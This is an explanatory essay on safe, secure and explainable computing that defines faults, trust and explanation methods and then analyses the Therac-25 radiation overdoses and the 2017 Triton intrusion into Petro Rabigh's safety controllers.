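# Safe, Secure and Explainable Computers: Why People Need the Reasons Behind Machine Decisions

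## What it means for a computer to be safe, secure and explainable

A computer system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm to people or their surroundings. It is secure if it withstands deliberate attacks, and explainable if people can learn why it produced a particular output. A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A lift with an unguarded maintenance password may carry passengers for thirty years without hurting anyone, and a bank's login page can keep thieves out yet give honest customers no reason when it rejects them.

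Safety and security are worth having for their own sake, but people mostly want explanations so that they can tell whether to believe the machine or what has gone wrong inside it. Whether explanations let them do either is an empirical question, and asking it precisely requires some terminology.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which resulted from work on terminology that began with a joint committee in 1980. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong line in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as a false number in memory. A failure occurs when the service users get differs from the service they should get.

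Suppose the software of a hospital drug pump ignores commas, so it reads "1,5" as 15. This fault is present from the first day, but it stays dormant as long as every nurse types a decimal point. When a nurse types a comma, the fault produces an error: the pump's memory holds a dose ten times too large. If a separate limit blocks any dose above 10, the error goes no further and may go unnoticed. If there is no limit, the patient gets the overdose, and the pump has failed. The chain can then start again in the ward's whole system of treatment, because the failure of a part is a fault in whatever contains it.

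Some faults are hard to find because they lie dormant. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large programs are elusive, meaning they act only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. A person who reports such a failure may face an expert who has run the machine all day and seen nothing wrong. This happened with the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The problem is worse when no alarm sounds, because users then learn of the failure only from its consequences.

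A specification, the document that sets out what a system should do, can be faulty too. A machine may meet its specification exactly and still fail the people who use it because the document left something out. Avižienis and colleagues therefore judge failure against the system's intended function rather than its specification, and they accept that people will sometimes disagree about whether a failure has happened.

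### Safety and security

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". They define security as a combination of confidentiality (nobody learns what they have no right to learn), integrity (nobody makes unauthorised changes) and availability (the system is ready when authorised people need it).

Another way to draw the line is by cause. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, assign accidental failures to safety and malicious attacks to security. Usually the two divisions agree. They come apart in a case like the attack on a Saudi plant's safety controller, where the cause was malicious and the thing at risk was human life. Menon and Vidalis themselves accept that a system open to attack is open to accidents as a result. The division by consequence handles such cases better,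 since a worker hurt by an explosion is no less hurt because somebody intended it. So safety here means freedom from unacceptable harm to people or their surroundings, whatever the cause, and security means keeping confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. (Usage varies, and even institutions change their minds: Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as the government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.)

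Safety and security have much in common, and the same defects often undermine both. In the 2004 vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a vulnerability is a fault inside the system that lets something outside do harm. It is typically an honest mistake, such as a programmer forgetting to check the length of an input before copying it into memory, which an attacker then exploits deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues compare this kind of intrusion to stray radiation entering an unshielded circuit. Engineers in both fields also build in layers of protection, so that if one fails another still works, but neither field can promise perfection.

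Security differs from safety in practice because an attacker chooses what to disable and when. Suppose two backup units each break down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, both units will be down together on about one day in a million, which is why safety engineers like spare parts. But an attacker who knows a flaw that both units share can disable them on the same day, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Menon and Vidalis point out that even spares of different designs lose some of their value, because the threat is no longer random.

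They find a similar problem in the standard formula for risk, likelihood times consequence, which treats the two quantities as independent. This is reasonable for a valve, which does not break more often when a break would be expensive, but false for burglary, because a bigger prize attracts more attempts.

Safety and security engineers also disagree about updates, and both are right by the standards of their own field. A safety engineer who has spent months checking a system doesn't want it changed without another check, while a security engineer wants a newly discovered hole fixed the same day.

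### A door that must open in a fire

An electric door lock is a simple example of the conflict. Its designer has to decide whether the door will be locked or unlocked when the power fails. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the American government's medical research agency, gives the trade names for the two options. A lock that is unlocked without power is called fail-safe, and one that is locked without power is called fail-secure.

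A magnetic lock uses an electromagnet to hold a door shut for as long as current flows. Building codes typically require such locks to let people out when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022). This helps people escape a fire, because the door opens even if the flames destroy the wiring. But a burglar can also open the door by cutting the power. A lock that held both sides of the door shut when the power failed would keep the burglar out, but it might also trap the people inside. As long as one switch governs both sides of the door, no setting can both let people out and keep burglars out when the power fails.

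Real buildings mostly avoid the conflict between safety and security by treating the two sides of a door differently. Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* that the two terms describe only the outside of the door. Most hardware lets people leave whichever way it fails, because a handle or push bar on the inside works the latch mechanically. NIH can therefore recommend fail-secure locks for most doors, and it requires them for laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, provided people can still get out.

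Safety and security still conflict when the two sides of a door cannot have separate rules. Some stairwell doors must let people who have fled down the stairs back onto a floor, so codes require the stairwell side to be unlocked in an emergency, which also lets in an intruder on the stairs. At NIH, the fire marshal's division has authority over life safety and a different division over physical security, and whoever specifies a lock has to satisfy both. The same conflict arises in software. A controller that shuts down at the least sign of trouble may be very safe, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the plant.

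### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whereas trust is an attitude held by the user. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the resulting behavior. The definitions matter because researchers use these terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, call trust "accepted dependence" and say it can be unthinking or even unwilling, which is closer to what Lee and See mean by reliance.

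People can trust a system without relying on it, for example because they have no time to switch it on, or rely on it every day despite distrusting it because their employer gives them nothing else.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little, rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

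Ideally, people follow a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this appropriate reliance, and they call following wrong advice over-reliance. They reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and they warn that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

The final score doesn't show how well a user judges when to rely on a program. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. One user accepts every answer and scores 90, over-relying on the program ten times. Another rejects 15 answers, eight of them wrong and seven right, and scores 91. This user over-relies on the program twice and wrongly overrules it seven times. The scores are almost the same, but if the program got worse, only the second user would have much chance of noticing.

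### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. It matters who that person is, because a program that one person can understand may be a black box to another, who sees what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) list ten kinds of party, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people whom a decision affects.

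The oldest kind of explanation is the rule trace, a list of the rules that the program applied. *The door unlocked because the smoke detector was on, and rule 12 releases the lock when the smoke detector is on.* This only works if the program contains rules. Software that learns from data may contain only numbers, so researchers have to work out an explanation from the outside, which can also take the form of rules. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a search for conditions under which a model always gives the same output. Such rules describe the model's behaviour but are not written down inside it.

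Feature attribution scores each input for how much it counted for or against the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a program that diagnoses flu: *sneezing and headache counted for flu, the absence of fatigue counted against it.* Their method, LIME, gets such scores from any model by experiment. To explain a verdict on a document, it deletes words at random, thousands of times over, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model, in which every word has a fixed weight and only a few words may have one at all, to those results, counting most heavily the versions that stay close to the original. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

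$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The formula is candid about what the user gets, which is an imitation of the model, good near one case and simple enough to read.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "The heating would have come on if the window had been shut." The usual method, described in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is to find an altered input $x'$ that minimises $\lambda(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$. The first term is small when the model's output for $x'$ is close to the desired output $y'$, the second is small when $x'$ is close to the real input $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Trapp and Sadeghi (2025),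 in *From Facts to Foils*, showed smart home users both counterfactuals and ordinary causal explanations. The users preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to solve a problem, and causal explanations when they were in a hurry. The study had only 17 participants, so these results are only suggestive.

Finally, a system can explain a decision with examples, such as "This house is worth about £300,000 because three like it in the same street sold for about that." *Comparables XAI* (2026) recommends examples for lay users, on the grounds that logical rules and charts of feature scores require skills that most people other than engineers lack.

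### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these can be wrong about the machine. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given with it are the real ones. If those reasons are plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons.

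An explanation can help people without being faithful, so checking whether it helps does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, and they will make better decisions even though every explanation is false. Asking people to judge faithfulness directly does not work either, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

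A proper test of an explanation needs something that the explanation cannot influence. One test is to erase the words that supposedly mattered and see whether the output changes. Another is to scramble the model's internal numbers. If the method still gives the same explanation, it was never explaining that model, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work. A third is to try the method on models simple enough for the right answer to be known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with models that used at most ten features per case, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. This is a good result, but it does not establish how well LIME works on a large neural network, where the right answer is not known.

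The problem is even worse for language models, because they write fluent reasons on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful reasons can hide a model's faults, and adds that every available test of faithfulness is a proxy that relies on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation loses something by simplifying, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

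### Two claims about reasons

The case for explainable machines is that knowing the reasons for a machine's decisions lets users trust it to the right degree and lets people find and fix its faults.

When DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up its programme on explainable AI, its aims covered both trust and the correction of errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for would-be contractors, listed questions that a user should be able to answer, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Gunning, who ran the programme, later told *Communications of the ACM* that a main goal was "appropriate trust", meaning that people know when to trust a system and when not to. The slides gave correction less weight, putting "(perhaps)" after the aim of showing users how to correct mistakes and scoring correctability as extra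 credit.

Ribeiro and colleagues also make both claims and tested each in an experiment. For the trust claim, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the predictions, the number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

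That change is striking, but the experiment did not include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations made the students more discerning or just more suspicious. It also had no group that took a second look without explanations.

A full test of the trust claim has to include both right and wrong outputs from the machine. If the claim is true, people who see reasons will reject wrong outputs more often than people who don't, without rejecting more of the right ones. If they accept more right and wrong outputs alike, that counts against the claim, however satisfied they feel. It also counts against the claim if a sham explanation, or an accuracy figure alone, works as well as a real explanation.

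The experiment on repair is the better of the two. Ribeiro and colleagues took a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same collection but 57.3% on religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that the score fell because the program relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheist group. The researchers then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to look at explanations and strike out words that should not matter. After three rounds averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

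The strength of this design is that new cases show whether a repair holds. The repair claim has good support when an explanation leads someone to a fault that ordinary testing missed, and removing the fault makes the machine behave better on cases that played no part in the repair. Faithfulness matters more for repair than for trust. The punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system could help a user by accident, but they would send a repairer to the wrong place. The claim becomes weaker whenever an explanation misdirects a repairer like this, when people find the fault by reading the code or checking outputs against known answers instead, or when they learn the true reason for a failure and still cannot fix the machine.

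## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses of radiation in six known accidents. Nobody attacked the machine, and its operators were all trying to treat patients, so these were failures of safety rather than security. The accidents also bear on whether people need a machine's reasons, because the Therac-25's users had almost no explanation for its behavior. Its most notorious fault came to light only because one hospital physicist kept investigating it.

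Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators, but could not find out in detail how the manufacturer had written and checked its software. For *Fatal Dose*, the journalist Rose (1994) interviewed several of the physicists involved. She reports that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, and that the manufacturer called parts of the 1993 article inaccurate but would not say which parts.

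### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. It treated shallow tumours directly with an electron beam and deep ones with X-rays. To make the X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it. A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments. One position had magnets that spread the electrons over a safe area, and another had the target and the filter. A third had only a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

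If the machine produces the strong current while the turntable is in the wrong position, the beam reaches the patient at full strength.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. An interlock blocks a dangerous action until some condition holds, such as the turntable being in the right place. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years, starting from the code of an even older machine. The company's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ and, as Leveson and Turner note, gave no justification for the figure.

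Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, and the last column gives the cause the people involved first settled on or suspected.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Cause suspected at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | None found |
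| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL recreated it | Software, after fast editing |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Software, a different fault |

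Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The last Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of an arm.

### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. He lay face down on the table while the operator went to the console, outside the shielded room. She could normally have seen and heard him, but that day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

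She was well practiced and typed fast. She entered "x", for X-ray, as the mode, but the prescription called for "e", for electrons. This was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, and she pressed "B" to turn it on.

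After a moment the machine shut down. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", the milder of the machine's two kinds of stop. It also showed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, so the patient seemed to have received almost no radiation. The operator pressed "P", for proceed, as she always did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message and the same low reading.

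The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He knew from eight earlier sessions that this was wrong, and he was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit him. He pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock and sent him home, and he died five months later. After the accident, the clinic used the machine on other patients for the rest of the day.

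Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator prepared another man for electron treatment of a skin cancer on his face. She made the same slip and the same correction, and the same message came up. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran in to him. He died within three weeks.

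Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and asked the operator what she had done, which she remembered exactly. According to Rose, the two of them stayed at the console that Friday after everybody else had gone home, changing "x" to "e" over and over for hours until Malfunction 54 appeared. The malfunction occurred when the operator edited the prescription quickly, and Hager needed some practice before he was quick enough to produce it at will.

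Hager then measured the dose at about 804 rads, but he realised that his detector had reached the top of its range. After some adjustments, he put the dose above 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he could not reproduce the problem, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

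### Eight seconds

The Therac-25's program consisted of several tasks that effectively ran at the same time. They communicated through shared memory, and nothing made one task wait for another to finish changing the data there. This design can cause a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which task acts first.

One task handled the keyboard and stored the operator's chosen mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable. A second task read the low byte and turned the turntable to match. A third, called Datent (for "data entry"), read the high byte and used it to look up the beam settings. The second and third tasks prepared the machine from the same prescription, but they could read their halves of it at different times.

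The keyboard task also set the data-entry completion flag when the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The flag stayed set even if the operator then moved the cursor back up to correct something.

At Tyler, as Leveson and Turner reconstruct it, events ran like this:

1. The operator entered "x" and reached the command line. The shared variable now held X-ray mode, and the completion flag was set.
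2. Datent read its byte, looked up the settings for an X-ray beam, and called a routine to set the bending magnets, which steer the beam. This took about 8 seconds.
3. The routine set the magnets one after another, with a delay for each. During the delay the program was supposed to watch for edits, but it did so only while a second flag was up, and the delay code took that flag down at the end of its first run. From the second magnet onwards, no part of this routine was watching.
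4. Within the 8 seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and came back to the command line. The shared variable now held electron mode, and the turntable task moved the turntable accordingly.
5. The magnets finished. Datent had not registered the edit. It found the completion flag set and passed control to the next phase of treatment, and it did not run again.

The beam therefore had X-ray settings while the turntable was in the electron position. The screen correctly showed what the operator had typed, but the program apparently did not check that the beam and the turntable agreed. In engineers' terms, the fault was in how the program handled its flags, the error was the mismatch, and the failure was the burn. The fault could lie dormant as long as people typed slowly or made no mistakes. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident,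 which may well have happened because the operator had become faster at typing.

AECL made two changes to this part of the program. It moved the instruction that cleared the second flag, so that the flag stayed on until all the magnets were set, and it added a variable to show that the cursor was away from the command line. Leveson and Turner based their account on the description AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they admit that it leaves some questions unanswered.

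### Blown fuses in Chicago

AECL had borrowed some of the Therac-25's routines from the Therac-20, and the older machine had the same bug. A radiation therapy school at the University of Chicago had a Therac-20. Since the school acquired it, the machine had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began to practise, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would stop for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, heard about the overdoses in Tyler and tried to reproduce the fault. After two months, he connected the blown fuses to the way students used the machine. Beginners make many mistakes and correct them in odd ways, and certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses.

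The Therac-20's program went into the same kind of wrong state as the program at Tyler, and the school's machine blew a fuse. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam and kept the beam off when something was wrong.

Nobody in Chicago knew why the fuses blew, yet the beam stayed off, which is a problem for the view that safety depends on understanding. But the protection also made a clue to a lethal bug look like a nuisance. Borger connected the fuses to the bug only after the Tyler accidents gave him a reason to look for a link.

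### What the users had to go on

The Therac-25's malfunction codes ran from 1 to 64. According to an FDA memorandum that Leveson and Turner quote, the operator's manual did not mention them, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. At Tyler, a sheet on the side of the machine translated 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low.

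Those two possibilities call for opposite reactions. Even an operator who knew the official meaning would have had to check the dose display to decide between them, and the display showed 6 units out of 202. That reading was wrong for the same reason as Hager's first measurement. The concentrated beam had saturated the detectors, called ion chambers, which made them read low. So a clearer message could still have been wrong. If the programmer had put the dose reading into plain English, the operator would have read that her patient had received too little radiation.

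The machine did apparently register some sign of the danger, though. The beam shut off after 0.3 seconds, the time the software took to register three high pulses in a row. But the machine only displayed a number and paused. A message reporting the high pulses, or warning that the detectors might be out of range, would have given the operator a reason to stop.

She was also used to pauses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patient safety. At another clinic, a therapist reported that on some days there were about 40 stops for low dose rate alone. People stop reacting to warnings that are nearly always harmless, which is usually called alarm fatigue. The machine's design encouraged this, since operators could restart a paused treatment with the "P" key up to five times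 before a full reset was required. In Hamilton, the machine stopped five times in one session, showing "no dose" each time, and the operator pressed "P" after each of the first four.

It is hard to blame the operators for this. Pressing "P" had never done any harm before, and according to the testimony, the operator had learned in training of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. The operators did over-rely on the machine at the moments that mattered, but nothing on the screen distinguished those moments from the forty others.

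Unlike the operators, the hospitals' physicists got explanations from AECL, but they were bad ones. After the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company answered that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch that indicated the turntable's position, modified the assembly, and wrote to hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

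The letter misled the hospital staff at Yakima. When a woman there developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985, the staff looked for causes outside the machine. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they didn't. AECL sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed that the machine could have malfunctioned.

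This evidence partly supports and partly undermines the claim that reasons help people trust a machine to the right degree. People who were given no reasons trusted the Therac-25 far too much, as the claim predicts. But the people who received the most detailed reasons also trusted it too much, because the reasons were false and they could not check them. No clinic had a true and timely account of what the machine was doing, so the case cannot show whether staff would have judged better with one.

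Even after Hager's discovery, AECL was slow to explain the problem to users. On 15 April 1986 it wrote to all of them, telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key cap and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard and gave no reason for disabling the key, and it made AECL send another letter. The objection seems right, because a busy clinic that doesn't know the key can kill a patient will be tempted to put it back to avoid retyping a whole prescription after every slip.

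### Would better messages have been enough?

Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue". They blame poor software engineering and, above all, a design that relied on software alone for safety. They also warn against hunting for individual bugs, because there will always be another one.

On 17 January 1987, a different software fault gave a man in Yakima perhaps a hundred times the 86 rads he was due to receive. It was unrelated to the editing fault, so even a perfect understanding of Malfunction 54 would not have prepared anyone for it. While the machine was being prepared, its program ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the program had to check the turntable's position. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and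 the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full strength with the turntable still in the mirror position.

AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which Yakima had not yet received, would have prevented the accident. They included a circuit that would shut off the beam, independently of the software, after a single pulse that was too strong, whichever bug had produced it. Rose describes a convincing demonstration later in 1987, when the Yakima machine had all its new protection. David Judd, the hospital's physicist, and an AECL representative aimed the beam at a piece of plastic and tried to cause an accident. They disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, switched the cursor-up key back on and reloaded the old software, but the device that measured the dose in each pulse still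 shut the machine down.

The timing also supports Leveson and Turner. Malfunction 54 appeared after the beam had fired, so the interlock mattered more to the patient than any explanation. A better message in March might have spared the first Tyler patient his second burst, but in April the operator did not press "P" and her patient still died.

Explanations could have done more between the accidents. If the staff at Tyler had known in March that "Malfunction 54" could mean an overdose, they would have had good reason not to treat anyone else that afternoon, and not to resume treatments on 7 April after tests had found nothing. The accident in Marietta had happened ten months before that, but the feature that printed treatment data had been switched off there, so there was no paper record to examine. Leveson and Turner write that it was users who found the problems, and that users can do this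 only if manufacturers inform them. When users asked AECL in 1987 for a printed record of the machine's actions and access to the program's source code, the company replied that there was no memory for the record and refused to provide the code.

Leveson (2017) returned to the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25* and similarly argued that operators cannot be expected to catch a machine's errors without some means of detecting them. In some later radiotherapy accidents, she writes, operators could not see or react to the error messages and were blamed afterwards. She also thinks that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. If so, the Tyler bug is not typical, and the lesson of its repair may not apply to a program that does exactly what its specification demands.

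Still, there is good evidence that reasons help people repair this kind of fault, and the comparison with Hamilton strengthens it. AECL never reproduced the Hamilton accident. It guessed that a switch was the cause, fixed the switch, and conceded in its final report that it could not be sure. Ed Miller of the FDA later concluded that Hamilton had probably involved the same counter fault as Yakima in 1987. If so, the wrong explanation left a lethal bug in place for eighteen months. Hager's explanation was better tested, because he could reproduce the failure whenever he liked. Within days AECL's engineers had also reproduced it and found the fault.

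Hager, however, worked out the circumstances in which the machine failed from the operator's memory and a long evening at the keyboard, not from anything the machine told him. Only AECL, which had the code, could find the mechanism. The case is therefore better evidence that reasons are useful than that machines should supply them, though a log of keystrokes and their timing would have saved him much of that time.

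AECL hired a consultant to inspect the program, who found no way for the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy to go wrong. But *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes the final report as saying that the inspection could not provide a high level of confidence in those functions, because the code was so complex and the time so short. For those two functions, AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

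## The attack on a Saudi plant's safety system

The Therac-25 became safer once its maker added protection that did not depend on the treatment computer. Large chemical plants have a separate safety system of this kind from the start. In 2017, intruders broke into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, using malicious software that investigators called Triton or Trisis. The attack did no physical damage, but the plant's safety equipment stopped production twice, and the people who looked into the first stoppage did not realise it was an attack.

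### What the safety system does

A plant like Petro Rabigh uses one set of computers to keep temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A second set, the safety instrumented system, monitors the plant for dangerous conditions and stops the process when it detects one, for example by cutting off the flow of a gas that has become too hot. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, explains that safety controllers work independently of the ordinary control system and can prevent it from running the equipment. E&E News, an energy news service, compares these controllers to a household circuit breaker because they act without human approval.

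Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three processors running the same logic. The controller compares their outputs on every cycle and takes a processor out of service if its output differs from the other two. A fault that flips a digit in one processor's memory therefore cannot cause a wrong decision by itself. Safety controllers can also put their outputs into a known safe state if the processors or the power fail. In a refinery that usually means shutting down, so a broken safety system tends to cause financial losses rather than deaths.

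### The shutdown in June

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a Triconex controller tripped and took part of the plant offline. Nobody could see why, because everything seemed to be working normally. Production resumed after a week. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, concludes that intruders had been in the company's network since at least May and had tripped the controller by accident.

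People still dispute who missed this. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, told a 2019 conference that Schneider had examined the controller's logs and mechanics and blamed the trip on a mechanical failure. In a statement published in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the main processors, which cut their power and cleared their memory, and sent them to a laboratory in California. The laboratory could therefore test only whether the parts worked. It found that they did, and Schneider sent them back. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant, and Idaho National Laboratory attributes the diagnosis to the refinery's engineers in one passage and to Schneider's in another.

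Everyone treated the June shutdown as an equipment problem, and the plant restarted with the intruders still inside its network.

If Schneider's account is right, the laboratory was correct that the parts were sound, but its finding was misleading because the problem had been in the contents of the processors' memory, which were gone before anyone looked. The engineers at Tyler who could not reproduce Malfunction 54 were in a similar position, except that no attacker was involved.

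### The shutdown in August

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system stopped the plant again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time six controllers were involved. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they shut down safely because the program code on their redundant processors had failed a validation check.

The engineers searched more widely and found strange traffic between the office network and the workstations used to run the plant. The two should have been isolated from each other. Gutmanis and a team from Saudi Aramco, the oil company that part-owned Petro Rabigh, then found the Triton files and a lot of other malicious software. At first they could not rule out an insider. The plant stayed shut down for ten days.

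The misdiagnosis gave the intruders two more months, and Gutmanis said they ran their software several times in that period. It also led to a second stoppage, which Idaho National Laboratory says cost about 938,000 dollars in revenue. That figure looks far too low for a complete shutdown. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than 9 billion dollars, or roughly 25 million a day, so ten days without production would have cost about 250 million. Either most of the complex kept running or the figure covers only part of the loss.

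The danger was probably worse than the financial loss. For two months, the plant ran with a safety system that intruders could reach. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the targeted controllers monitored burner management and sulphur recovery systems, where a malfunction could cause explosions or release toxic gas.

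A better explanation from the controller might have helped the engineers in June. A record that survived the loss of power and showed a problem with the program, rather than a high pressure or a worn part, would have given them a reason to examine the software. But an intruder who can rewrite a controller's program may also be able to rewrite its records to mislead people, whereas the Therac-25's dose display was misleading by accident. To detect an attack, people need evidence that the attacker cannot alter, such as a log on a separate machine.

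### What the intruders wanted

The intruders almost certainly did not want the shutdowns, which exposed them. FireEye, the American security firm Petro Rabigh hired to investigate, pointed out that they could have just ordered the controllers to halt. Instead, they made several attempts at something more elaborate, according to FireEye's analysis, quoted by TechTarget. Security Affairs reports that FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by accident.

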